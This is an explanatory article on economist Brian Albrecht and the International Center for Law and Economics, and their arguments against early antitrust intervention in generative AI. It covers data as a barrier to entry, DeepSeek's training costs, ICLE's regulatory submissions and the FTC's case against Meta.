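# Brian Albrecht and the International Center for Law and Economics on competition in generative AI

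## Who are Brian Albrecht and ICLE, and what were regulators asking?

Brian Albrecht is an economist who works on prices, information and competition policy. Since 2022 he has been chief economist of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre that argues against early antitrust intervention in generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned that software into a mass product. By the summer of 2024, competition authorities in Brussels, London and Washington were asking whether the largest technology companies would end up controlling it. ICLE told each of them much the same thing, that new firms were thriving and heavy enforcement could do more harm than good. Albrecht's colleagues wrote and signed those responses. He makes similar arguments himself, but starts from a more general question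 about what high prices and large market shares can prove.

### How Albrecht thinks about market power

According to *Brian Albrecht*, his staff page at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), Albrecht studied physics and political science before earning a doctorate in economics at the University of Minnesota, and taught at Kennesaw State University before joining ICLE. He also writes a newsletter, Economic Forces. His website, *Brian C. Albrecht*, describes him as working in the tradition of price theory, which uses basic supply-and-demand reasoning to explain complicated economic behaviour, and lists Milton Friedman, George Stigler, Gary Becker and Friedrich Hayek among his influences. According to the site, this approach leads him to be sceptical of aggressive antitrust enforcement, particularly against technology companies, and he thinks many of the US government's cases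 against Google, Meta and Apple involve no clear harm to consumers.

A firm has market power when it can keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. Nobody can observe that level, so economists use stand-ins: the markup (how far the price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit), the firm's profits, and the concentration of sales among a few firms. Albrecht doubts that any of these proves market power. A markup may rise because the product improved. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so any price that recovers the cost of writing it will look like an enormous markup on the next copy, even if the company earns an ordinary return overall.

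He and four colleagues made the case about profits to the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in February 2025, during its investigation of cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet. The CMA had provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft consistently earned more on their capital than that capital cost them. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) accept that finding but deny that it shows weak competition. They argue that companies whose risky investments succeed must earn above-normal returns, or nobody would make such investments, and that a successful innovator will have a lead until rivals catch up. They also concede that economic theory offers little guidance on how long such profits should last. This weakens their case, because if no one can say when a reward for innovation has lasted too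 long, high profits can't establish whether a firm faces enough competition.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. In the cloud submission, Manne and colleagues start from industry figures for early 2023, with Amazon at 32%, Microsoft at 23%, Google at 10%, Alibaba at 4% and IBM at 3%. The squares of those shares add up to 1,678. If a single firm held the remaining 28%, the index would be 2,462, and if 28 firms split it equally, 1,706. They point out that even the higher number counts as "moderately concentrated" under the 2010 US merger guidelines, although the CMA would call it highly concentrated. The US agencies had by then replaced those guidelines with a 2023 version that draws the "highly concentrated" line at 1,800. The CMA's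 own shares were 40–50% for Amazon and 30–40% for Microsoft, which can push the index past 3,000. Geography probably explains part of the gap, since ICLE used global figures and the CMA was looking at the UK.

Their deeper objection doesn't depend on the number. Drawing on work that the economist Harold Demsetz published in 1973, they say that a market may be concentrated because one firm is better, so concentration can result from competition and can rise when competition gets fiercer. They cite research by Sharat Ganapati, who found that rising concentration in US industries outside manufacturing between 1972 and 2012 was associated with higher productivity. They also acknowledge studies in which concentration in a particular industry did raise prices. Their argument therefore removes the presumption that concentration means weak competition, but it is little help in judging any one firm.

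Adams, Fruits and colleagues (2026), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to Canada's Competition Bureau that Albrecht co-signed, propose using market shares to rule out market power but not to prove it. A share below 30% would generally clear a firm. This makes some sense, because a small seller that raises its prices usually loses its customers, whereas a large one may or may not. But any errors the rule makes would be in clearing firms that do have market power.

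### The study with Ryan Decker

Albrecht's main empirical contribution here is a paper with the economist Ryan Decker, *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries* (2026). Business dynamism is how fast firms open, close, grow and shrink. Albrecht and Decker compared industries and found that the correlation between changes in markups and changes in dynamism was zero or positive, and that industries with larger markup increases had smaller declines in dynamism. This counts against a common account in which rising markups are a sign of growing market power, and that power has caused dynamism to decline. If that account were right, dynamism should have fallen most in the industries where markups rose most.

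The conclusion on *Brian C. Albrecht* is only that rising markups "may not be the culprit". Adams and colleagues go further and use the Albrecht-Decker finding to support the error-cost argument, which the judge Frank Easterbrook set out in 1984. He reasoned that when an authority wrongly bans a useful practice, the loss can be permanent because a legal ban does not correct itself, whereas when it wrongly tolerates a harmful one, the monopolist's high prices eventually attract rivals. Adams and colleagues treat the finding as evidence that this self-correction takes place.

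The finding does not fully support that conclusion. Measures of dynamism fell in high-markup industries too, though by less. A correlation across industries also cannot show that high returns drew entrants in, since a new technology could both raise markups and encourage new firms. The study does weaken the opposite claim, that a rising markup by itself shows a market is closed to newcomers. Adams and colleagues accept that correction may be slow where customers find it hard to switch, or where network effects (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it) favour a single winner. They would require those who want intervention to prove that such conditions exist in the market in question. Much of the disagreement between ICLE and the authorities is about whether they exist in generative AI.

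### ICLE and its money

ICLE describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan centre that applies economic analysis to law and regulation. Geoffrey Manne is its founder and president. Much of its output is replies to government consultations, and it also files court briefs. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2025) mention two such briefs, both supporting the defendants in US lawsuits over hotel-pricing software.

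Adams and colleagues include a standard disclosure that ICLE has received money from "numerous companies, foundations, and individuals", including firms whose interests favour the ideas in its work and firms whose interests oppose them. They say that the support is unrestricted unless a publication states otherwise, and that the views are their own. The disclosure names no donors and gives no amounts, so it does not show whether any company with a stake in the AI consultations supports ICLE, or how heavily.

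### Some antitrust vocabulary

Most of the regulators' questions were about foundation models. In the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI*, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang defines a foundation model as a single machine-learning system, trained on a large amount of data, that can handle a wide variety of tasks. In the same document, computer scientist Andrew Ng describes the industry as a stack, with semiconductors at the bottom, then cloud computing, then foundation models, and then the applications that customers use and pay for. A company can be weak in one layer and very strong in another, so the question "who dominates AI?" is hard to answer unless it specifies a layer.

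Competition lawyers break the question up by defining markets, which means deciding which products are close enough substitutes to count as competitors. Suppose a company sells an AI translation service. If its customers would readily go back to human translators, the company is a small player in a large translation market and has no market power. If they would not, it may lead a smaller market and have market power there. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) argue to the Justice Department that there is no single AI market, and that AI products may often compete with products that contain no AI.

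Once an authority has identified a market, it can act in several ways. In merger control, it predicts whether a deal would weaken competition. If so, it can block the deal or attach conditions, even though no one has done anything wrong yet. This power normally applies only when one company gains control of another, or at least real influence over it, which is why investments that stop short of a takeover cause so much argument. Because size alone is not illegal, an authority acting against a dominant firm has to show that the firm has substantial market power and has used it to shut out rivals or exploit customers. The EU and UK have also recently adopted rules that bind certain large platforms in advance, the EU through its Digital Markets Act and the UK through a 2024 law that lets the CMA give a firm "strategic market status".

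### What the authorities asked in 2024

The European Commission was the first to act, calling on 9 January 2024 for contributions on competition in virtual worlds and generative AI. Manne and Auer (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, quote one of its questions, about the role of data in providing generative AI systems, and focus their reply on it. They dispute that large stores of data protect the established platforms. They also say the call arose from many officials' belief that they had acted too late against the search and social-media giants. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said "we are still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0".

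The CMA's invitation of 24 April was narrower, covering Amazon's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, and Microsoft's hiring of former staff from the developer Inflection AI, together with related arrangements. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2024) replied on 9 May that the public facts might not justify even opening merger investigations.

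The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division held a workshop with Stanford University on 30 May and then took written comments. The workshop covered open and closed models, chips, health care, creators' rights and regulation. The speakers disagreed. According to the Department's report, Karen Croxson of the CMA said her team had identified more than 90 investments linking the biggest technology firms to model developers, and warned that powerful firms might restrict access to essential inputs. David George, of the venture-capital firm a16z, wanted the market for foundation models to "evolve a little bit" before anyone regulated the models for safety, and feared that compliance burdens would entrench the largest companies. Ng worried about the economy depending on very few model providers, but he too preferred regulating applications to regulating models. ICLE submitted its written comments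 on 15 July.

Eight days later the heads of four agencies issued a common position. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, signed for the Commission, the CMA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They named three risks: that a few companies would control key inputs such as chips, computing power, data and expertise; that firms already strong in digital markets would extend their power into AI; and that partnerships would let major firms co-opt potential rivals. Against these they set three principles:

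- Fair dealing: firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude rivals.
- Interoperability: AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the agencies would look hard at claims that this must cost privacy or security.
- Choice: customers should be able to leave a supplier, and investments in newcomers should not serve to sidestep merger review.

The statement created no new law, and each agency kept its own powers and remained free to make its own decisions. Vestager and colleagues accepted that some partnerships may do no harm. They disagree with ICLE mainly about when to act. They pledged to address risks before the harm became "entrenched or irreversible", while ICLE holds that an authority acting that early cannot yet tell harm from ordinary competition.

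### Who signed what

Albrecht, ICLE's chief economist, is named on only some of its AI work. His name first appears in February 2025, on a submission about Google, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, in which Manne, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) treat AI assistants as rivals to Google's search engine. A year later, when the CMA proposed detailed rules for the same search engine, Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) replied without him in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. He is also not named on the comments to the White House that the International Center for Law & Economics announced in *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025).

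| Date | Recipient and subject | Named authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | European Commission, generative AI | Manne and Auer |
| 9 May 2024 | CMA, AI partnerships | Manne, Auer, Zúñiga |
| 15 July 2024 | US Justice Department, competition in AI | Manne, Auer, Stout, Radic, Zúñiga |
| 3 February 2025 | CMA, Google search | Manne, Albrecht, Auer, Radic, Zúñiga |
| 18 February 2025 | CMA, cloud services | Manne, Albrecht, Auer, Radic, Zúñiga |
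| 4 August 2025 | Competition Bureau Canada, algorithmic pricing | Manne, Auer, Albrecht, Gilman, Radic |
| October 2025 | White House science office, AI regulation | Fruits, Sperry, Stout |
| 27 January 2026 | Competition Bureau Canada, enforcement guidelines | Adams, Fruits, Albrecht, Gilman, Manne |
| 19 February 2026 | CMA, rules for Google search | Auer, Oliveira Neto |

ICLE also took part in the EU's review of the Digital Markets Act, for which the Commission gathered views from July to September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *DMA Review Moves Forward* (2026). In its *ICLE Response to First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, ICLE opposes adding AI to the list of services the act covers. Ten earlier writings on AI are attached to the response, and Albrecht is a named author of only one, the cloud submission. Two of the others went to the competition authorities of Japan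 and Canada. The Canadian consultation, the Competition Bureau's *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024), ran from March to July 2024.

Of the submissions he did sign, the one on algorithmic pricing deals most directly with a use of AI. The Canadian bureau had asked whether software that sets prices automatically might help competitors collude. Manne and colleagues answer that algorithms amplify existing market conditions. They argue that software may make coordination easier where sellers are few, products are alike and entry is hard, but that elsewhere it mostly speeds up price competition. They therefore give concentration some weight, though only in combination with other conditions, whereas the cloud submission treats it as a poor guide to harm.

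Albrecht's other work on AI competition consists of articles under his own name, including one on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The claim that data does little to protect the big platforms came from Manne and Auer, who published an article on it in February 2024, a month before they sent their comments to the Commission.

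## Do large stores of data protect big technology firms in generative AI?

Manne and Auer (2024) argued in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that Google, Meta and Amazon were not dominating generative AI, even though they have records of what billions of people search for, write, watch and buy. If data is what makes AI good, those firms should dominate the field. Manne and Auer developed this argument in their comments to the European Commission. They were right that a newcomer could succeed without a big platform's data, but their claim that data adds little for a firm that also has money, popular products and some control over how people reach the web is harder to support.

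### The feedback loop

In a data-network effect, people generate data by using a product, the company uses that data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users, who generate more data. A newcomer with a cleverer design but few users may never collect enough data to show that its design is better. Some economists think the advantage also carries over into neighbouring markets. Manne and Auer quote Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla, who argue that data from one market can help a firm run a product more efficiently in another. The data can also make entry less risky, since a search company can learn from people's queries what they are starting to want.

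Authorities had already acted on this theory. In December 2020 the Commission cleared Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit on condition that Google keep Fitbit data out of its advertising business. The US Federal Trade Commission cited Meta's data on virtual-reality users when it tried to block Meta's purchase of a fitness app called Within. Manne and Auer think the evidence behind such decisions is thin. They point out that the Furman report, a 2019 review for the UK government, cited only two empirical studies on incumbents' data advantage, and that the two contradicted each other.

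They also object to calling data a barrier to entry. Firms use data to make products better or cheaper. If that counts as a barrier, they say, then so does competition, and firms would have to hold back to leave room for rivals. This is a good reason not to treat owning data as an offence, but it doesn't settle whether newcomers can enter the market. Each improvement a firm makes with its data may benefit users, while the feedback loop still keeps out a firm that would have served them better with the same data.

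### How much is more data worth?

Manne and Auer's main argument is that data has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit improves a product less than the one before. They cite a 2019 literature review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data, and their own 2021 review, which reached a similar view. On this view, a firm needs enough data but not the most, a requirement more firms can meet. Both reviews were published before ChatGPT's release, so they cover earlier digital services.

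Diminishing returns reduce the advantage of having more data, but whether a smaller firm can compete also depends on what customers want. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's quality is 100 × D/(D + 10), where D is the amount of data behind it. A firm with D = 90 scores 90, and a firm with eleven times as much data, D = 990, scores 99. The first 90 units of data add 90 points of quality, and the next 900 add only nine. If customers will accept slightly lower quality for a lower price or a nicer design, the smaller firm can do well. If the two products cost the same and everyone buys only the best, the larger firm gets every customer.

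Better engineering could close the gap, and Manne and Auer believe its effect "swamps" that of data volume. In the example, engineers at the smaller firm might find a method that raises the ceiling from 100 to 112. The firm would then score 100.8 and overtake its rival. But engineers change jobs and publish papers, and once the larger firm adopts the same method, it scores 110.9 and leads again. The larger firm's private records are much harder to copy. How much better engineering helps the smaller firm therefore depends largely on how long its lead lasts, which Manne and Auer do not estimate.

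They also argue that firms can replace much of the data the platforms hold with public data, synthetic data (generated to imitate real data) or a small amount of carefully selected, high-quality material. In one image-generation study they cite, researchers improved a model's pictures a lot by fine-tuning it (giving an existing model further training) on a surprisingly small set of attractive images. The study supports careful selection, but a model has usually learned from a far larger collection before fine-tuning, so the small set adds to that collection rather than replacing it. Their example of a public dataset is GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, which is little evidence of where developers get the mass of text from which a model learns language.

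Albrecht and the International Center for Law and Economics are more convincing when they say that data has to suit the task. Someone starting a travel business would learn more from a booking site's records than from Google's general profiles of its users. Uber started without customer data and competed with taxi companies that had it. Google overtook Yahoo, and TikTok grew alongside Instagram, even though Google and TikTok each started with far fewer users.

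Manne and Auer condense all this into five takeaways for the Commission:

1. Data can be very valuable, but the benefits tend to shrink past a certain threshold.
2. A platform's ability to generate valuable information does not depend on how many users it has or how much data it has already acquired.
3. The most important datasets are not always proprietary.
4. Technological advances and engineering decisions matter far more than the amount of data a platform owns.
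5. How a platform uses data arguably matters more than what data it has, or how much.

Most of this is moderate, but the claim that user numbers don't matter is stronger than their evidence supports. It is hard to reconcile even with the first takeaway, since more data does help below the threshold. One of their own examples, Grammarly, also counts against it, because the writing assistant learns from its users' corrections to improve its suggestions for everybody.

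### The Hagiu and Wright model

The Grammarly example comes from a 2023 theoretical paper by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, which Manne and Auer call perhaps the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Hagiu and Wright model competition between firms that learn from their customers, and distinguish two kinds of learning. Across-user learning, as at Grammarly, improves the product for everyone, including people who have never tried it, so a firm with more customers can attract new ones more easily. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer the firm learns from. For example, a chatbot that remembers someone's job and preferred writing style is no better for anyone else, but that person becomes less willing to switch because a rival would have to learn those details again.

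According to Manne and Auer, Hagiu and Wright conclude that these effects can be large or small, and that an incumbent's advantage varies accordingly. The model helps identify when data protects a firm, but it provides no evidence that the protection is weak in generative AI.

Hagiu and Wright's model better supports Albrecht and the center's warning about remedies. One popular proposal would force the leading firm to share its data. In the model, this helps consumers when one firm is far enough ahead, because the laggard becomes a stronger competitor. When the firms are close, it can leave consumers worse off. A firm has a reason to subsidise customers now if their data will help it win business later. If it has to share that data with its rival, each customer is worth less to it, so it offers a smaller subsidy. Hagiu and Wright also find that privacy rules which slow learning tend to favour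 the incumbent, because the entrant has more left to learn.

An authority considering data sharing would therefore need to know which firm is ahead and by how much. In 2023 the apparent leader in chatbots was OpenAI, a startup. If user numbers are a fair guide to the gap, the argument for forced sharing would have supported requiring OpenAI to give data to Google.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Google's recovery

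Manne and Auer told the Commission that ChatGPT held an estimated 60% of the market, but warned that reliable numbers were hard to find. They reported that ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. Midjourney, Dall-E and Stable Diffusion led among image generators in August 2023, although Google and Meta had enormous collections of pictures and video and had worked on AI for years. Manne and Auer concluded that the newcomers would not have reached these positions if data consistently gave a firm a significant advantage.

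This evidence rules out the strongest version of the theory, in which nobody can enter without a platform's data. It shows less about how the competition would develop. Google had released Bard only in March 2023, so the comparison captures it soon after its launch. Manne and Auer took the visitor figures from an article by the web-analytics firm Similarweb, and according to its headline, Bard grew 187% the following month while ChatGPT's growth flattened. They acknowledged that they could not say whether the startups' success would last, and that the platforms' existing services might become an advantage once the industry turned to making money and operating at scale.

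Google has since recovered strongly. In July 2026 the chatbot, now called Gemini, had 950 million monthly users, and its daily users had tripled in a year, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, had more than a billion monthly users. By late October the Gemini app had also reached a billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that a Google model called Carbon had ranked first on one index of AI performance.

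At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT was still well ahead of Google's Gemini. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, report that ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use that December, compared with 14.6% for Gemini and 12.6% for Microsoft's Copilot. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum*, describes research on mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025 that put ChatGPT at about 79% and Gemini at about 12%. These two measures and the 2023 visitor counts all differ, so they can't be combined into one trend. The mobile app researchers found that every major model launch coincided with growth across the whole market, with little sign that one company's gains came at another's expense. They doubt that this will continue when growth slows or investors become less generous.

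Google's recovery is good evidence that being an incumbent helps, but much weaker evidence that data was the cause, because Google has other advantages. The researchers say it follows an "ecosystem" strategy, in which Gemini brings in very little money directly and draws on the company's wider platform. Google also has its own cloud business and the money to support a product that earns little.

### Are the incumbents also the best check on OpenAI?

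Elsewhere in the submission, Manne and Auer thought OpenAI was building a sizeable lead, and that it was at least arguable that its most important competition would come from the older platforms. If authorities stopped those platforms from adding AI to their products or forming partnerships with startups, they might end up protecting OpenAI. The growth of Google's Gemini since then makes the forecast of competition from older platforms look good.

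But the claim that the platforms are better placed than other startups to challenge the leader seems to conflict with the argument that their data is worth little. Both can be true, because the platforms have other assets, such as cash, computing power and products that people already use every day. But this explanation concedes much of what regulators feared, since the agency heads' joint statement was not only about data.

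A similar difficulty applies to OpenAI. If data loops are weak, OpenAI's many users should give it little lasting protection, and there is less need to preserve the incumbents as a check on it. If the loops are strong, they may protect OpenAI now and could protect Google later. The most defensible reading is that the platforms have enough advantages to be serious rivals but not enough to be sure of winning, which fits the record so far. But that reading depends on how large the advantages are, and Manne and Auer examined only one of the platforms' assets in any detail.

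### Who can still get the data?

Six months after ICLE's submission, three officials in the Commission's competition department, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), published *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*. The paper draws on about 120 contributions and does not necessarily represent the Commission's official position. The officials worry more about data than Manne and Auer do. They think access to large, high-quality datasets could become a bottleneck in pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of material. Copyright law is uncertain, and publishers charge enough for licences to keep out startups that lack funding from a large platform. The officials add that synthetic data is generally not considered a complete substitute for real data.

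The cost of data licences is a separate problem from the one ICLE set out to address. A rich firm can buy data it never collected, so its advantage comes from having money rather than from its users' records.

Kowalski and colleagues are more uncertain than alarmed about feedback loops. Pre-training costs too much for developers to repeat whenever new data arrives. But developers can still learn from users' corrections and uploaded files, so a model with more users may give better answers and attract still more people. The officials say these effects may become barriers to entry, especially where a company builds AI into a larger set of products.

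In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that looking at one dataset at a time misses how large firms' advantage builds up. She works at the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies. Large firms combine data from their own users with licensed content, material taken from the web and synthetic data. They also hold data from the past, set the terms on which others can get data, and have products that keep generating more. She regards synthetic data as derivative, because generating it well requires a good model, which depends on good real data.

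Her strongest example is Google Search. She says website owners cannot keep their content out of Google's AI features without risking their visibility in search results, where most of their readers may come from. A startup that wants the same content cannot put that pressure on them. Collecting data from the web has also become harder since OpenAI trained its first models. X and Reddit restrict automated copying, and Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of global web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. OpenAI's success may therefore be a poor guide to the next startup's chances, because more of the web is now closed to AI developers or available only for a fee.

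Radsch offers a framework with illustrations and does not measure how much any source of data improves a model. She concedes that exclusivity between a content owner and an AI developer is extremely rare in the deals made public so far, and she thinks licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains true. But she worries that other terms can have a similar effect, for example when a deal ties a publisher to one company's cloud service.

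Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, make the opposing case and build directly on the ICLE argument. They are not replying to Radsch, who cites a 2025 version of their paper. They treat data as a cost of doing business that investors will fund if the prospects are good. They count a cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. They point to large public datasets and a growing trade in licensed ones, and note that owners have an incentive to sell to small developers as well as large ones.

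Albrecht and the International Center for Law and Economics also dispute that chatbots have the kind of network effect that protects social media. People join Instagram because their friends are there, which isn't why they choose a chatbot. They accept that more users may still improve a chatbot's answers, though less so for specialised products. A facial-recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million of one sex or race. They agree with their opponents that synthetic data can't fully replace real data, and that models which rely on it too heavily may get worse over time.

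The remaining dispute is largely over how to respond. Abbott and Marar would leave any abuse to existing antitrust law. Radsch doubts that this works, and cites the US case in which Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly. In her view, the remedies left Google in control of its accumulated data and free to use it in AI. If that data proves valuable, the benefit will be hard to undo with a ruling years later.

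## Can newcomers still challenge the leading AI developers?

A newcomer to AI needs money and computing power as well as data. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, apparently for a small fraction of the cost. The following month, in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, Albrecht cited the model as evidence that dominance in AI was more fragile than investors and regulators had believed. He argued that threats to a leading company rarely come from where it expects them, and gave the iPhone's displacement of Palm and BlackBerry as an example. He acknowledged that DeepSeek itself might never displace anyone.

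### What did DeepSeek's $5 million buy?

Albrecht wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly spent "just $5 million on compute", which he called a rounding error beside the budgets of the leading labs. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes V3, the base for the company's later reasoning model. The report counts 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. About 96% of that went on pre-training, which used 2,048 chips to process 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in less than two months.

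Albrecht rounded DeepSeek's figure down slightly and correctly called it a compute cost, but his comparison is misleading because it sets the cost of one successful training run against the entire budgets of companies that also pay for staff, failed experiments and answering customers' questions. DeepSeek's engineers state that the figure excludes their earlier research and their trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the extra training behind the reasoning model that caused the stir.

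In *Olmo 3* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, explain that such figures leave out much of the cost of experimentation. At $2 per chip-hour, their own 32-billion-parameter model would have cost $2.75 million, but that largely covers applying a training method they had already developed. They still had to experiment after pre-training, and in one step they tested four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

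Repeating a known method is much cheaper than discovering one. This helps Albrecht's case, because DeepSeek published its methods and newcomers can skip some of the experiments. But the leading developers can apply the same methods with far more chips.

Albrecht's argument that cheaper methods would weaken Nvidia's pricing power has held up less well. He put the gross margin on its AI chips (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of producing them) above 90%. Nvidia does not publish a separate figure for those chips. It reported a company-wide gross margin of about 75% both for the financial year that ended in January 2025 and for the quarter that ended in January 2026, so a year of more efficient training had not visibly reduced it.

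Margins might have risen further without DeepSeek, so the figures don't refute Albrecht, but they suggest that he considered only one of two opposing effects. Cheaper AI lets a developer buy fewer chips for a given job, but it also makes more jobs worth doing. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware. Albrecht also imagined models running on consumer processors that cost less than $1,000 instead of the $40,000 processors the industry uses, which is realistic for small models but not for the full V3.

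### Khan's opposite reading

Lina Khan, who had just left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine" in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, an opinion article for The New York Times (Khan, 2025). She argued that Google, Apple and Amazon had kept their dominance mainly by buying rivals and building barriers around their businesses, and had lost the habit of radical invention. In her account, a Chinese company challenged them cheaply even though they had cash, data and computing power, and the US government barred Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips. A commentary that Brookings (2025) republished from TIME magazine made a similar argument.

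Khan compared the technology giants to Boeing. US officials treated Boeing as a national champion and let it buy its last domestic rival in 1997, which harmed its culture and safety. She credited the antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft with making room for Silicon Valley. For AI, she wanted developers to release enough information about their models for smaller firms to build on them without having to accept a dominant company's prices.

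Albrecht replied that her example undermines her argument, because DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the American giants were as unassailable as she suggests. He also objected to her view that enforcers must be especially vigilant when a technology is changing fast, arguing that this is when they are least able to predict how competition will develop.

His reply rebuts the view that the giants are unbeatable, but Khan's charge was that they had grown complacent, and an outsider can surprise a complacent company. DeepSeek is also a poor test of American markets, because it shows that a well-funded team can build a strong model but gives little evidence of whether a US startup could reach customers through Google's phones or Microsoft's office software. Khan's argument has a weakness too. She points out that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language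 models, and that it took independent firms to realise its potential, but those firms entered the market while Google was dominant.

Albrecht and Khan are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Albrecht wanted regulators to ensure that incumbents can't "squash emerging alternatives before they can mature", a goal consistent with Khan's views. They disagree about whether regulators can recognise such conduct in time.

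### Who counts as a competitor?

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in its antitrust case against Meta. The FTC had alleged a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it limited to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. It excluded TikTok and YouTube on the grounds that people use them for entertainment. In *Let's Learn From Meta's Antitrust Case What Not To Do With AI*, published in RealClearMarkets, Albrecht draws on the case to argue that authorities should define markets by what customers switch to rather than by what a product is "for".

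The standard tool for defining a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. A proposed market is too narrow if a single company that owned every product in it could not profit from making them all slightly more expensive or slightly worse, because too many customers would leave. The market should then include the products those customers would switch to.

According to the law firm WSGR, the clearest evidence that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta came from an experiment in which Meta paid people a small amount not to use Facebook. They spent much of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. Albrecht notes that when Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, more people turned to TikTok than to any other platform, and far fewer to Snapchat. Once Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta's share was too low to imply a monopoly, and it was falling. He also refused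 to infer monopoly power from Meta's high profits, since the FTC had not ruled out that they came from research spending or good management. Albrecht and his colleagues had made much the same argument about cloud computing.

Switching evidence has a weakness that economists call the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about DuPont's packaging. A monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave. At that price, many products look like good substitutes even though customers would not have considered them at a competitive price. An authority that relied on switching alone could miss a monopoly that already exists. The same applies to a free service that has let its quality decline.

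The FTC announced on 20 January that it was appealing the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). It still maintains that Meta kept its monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg had held that the FTC must prove a monopoly at the time of his decision. In May, the agency argued that he should have looked at 2020, when it sued, Law360 reported. Meta answered in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in early October, MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

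Albrecht predicts that cases over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, or over cloud companies' deals with AI developers, would fail if the government built them like the FTC's case against Meta. That holds for a monopolisation case, but WSGR point out that the FTC would have had less to prove if it had challenged Meta's purchases when they happened. Merger review considers a deal's likely future effects, so the government could challenge a new AI deal without showing that anyone has a monopoly today.

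Manne, Auer and colleagues raised the problem of defining AI markets with the Justice Department in 2024. They proposed starting with who the customers are and what they are buying, and then asking whether AI changes the product enough to create a separate market. An AI spell-checker probably competes with ordinary spell-checkers. A model that writes fluent text might belong in a market of its own, though they leave that open. They also say an authority should examine switching costs, among other things, and ask for "epistemic humility" about where the boundaries lie. That humility is reasonable, but it also limits ICLE's own claims, because ICLE can't be confident that nobody dominates a market without knowing where that market ends.

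### AI assistants as rivals to Google Search

In February 2025, Albrecht signed a submission that applied these ideas to Google. The CMA was deciding whether the company had "substantial and entrenched" market power in search, where its UK share had stayed above 90%. Manne, Albrecht and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a nearby Italian restaurant, who could ask an AI assistant, use a search engine, or open TripAdvisor or Instagram. They argue that all of these meet the same need, yet the CMA's proposed market might include only the search engine.

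Manne and colleagues suggest that the CMA might define the market by users' needs. This is hard to reconcile with Albrecht's later article on Meta, because a market for "finding information" is also defined by what products are for. The two positions are consistent only if evidence of switching decides both cases, and there was little such evidence in early 2025. They cite a report that 8% of Americans considered ChatGPT their "go-to search engine", and figures showing that Microsoft's Bing had raised its worldwide share from 10.51% to 12.23% in a year. They also mention companies that could enter, such as Apple, which had denied any plan to do so.

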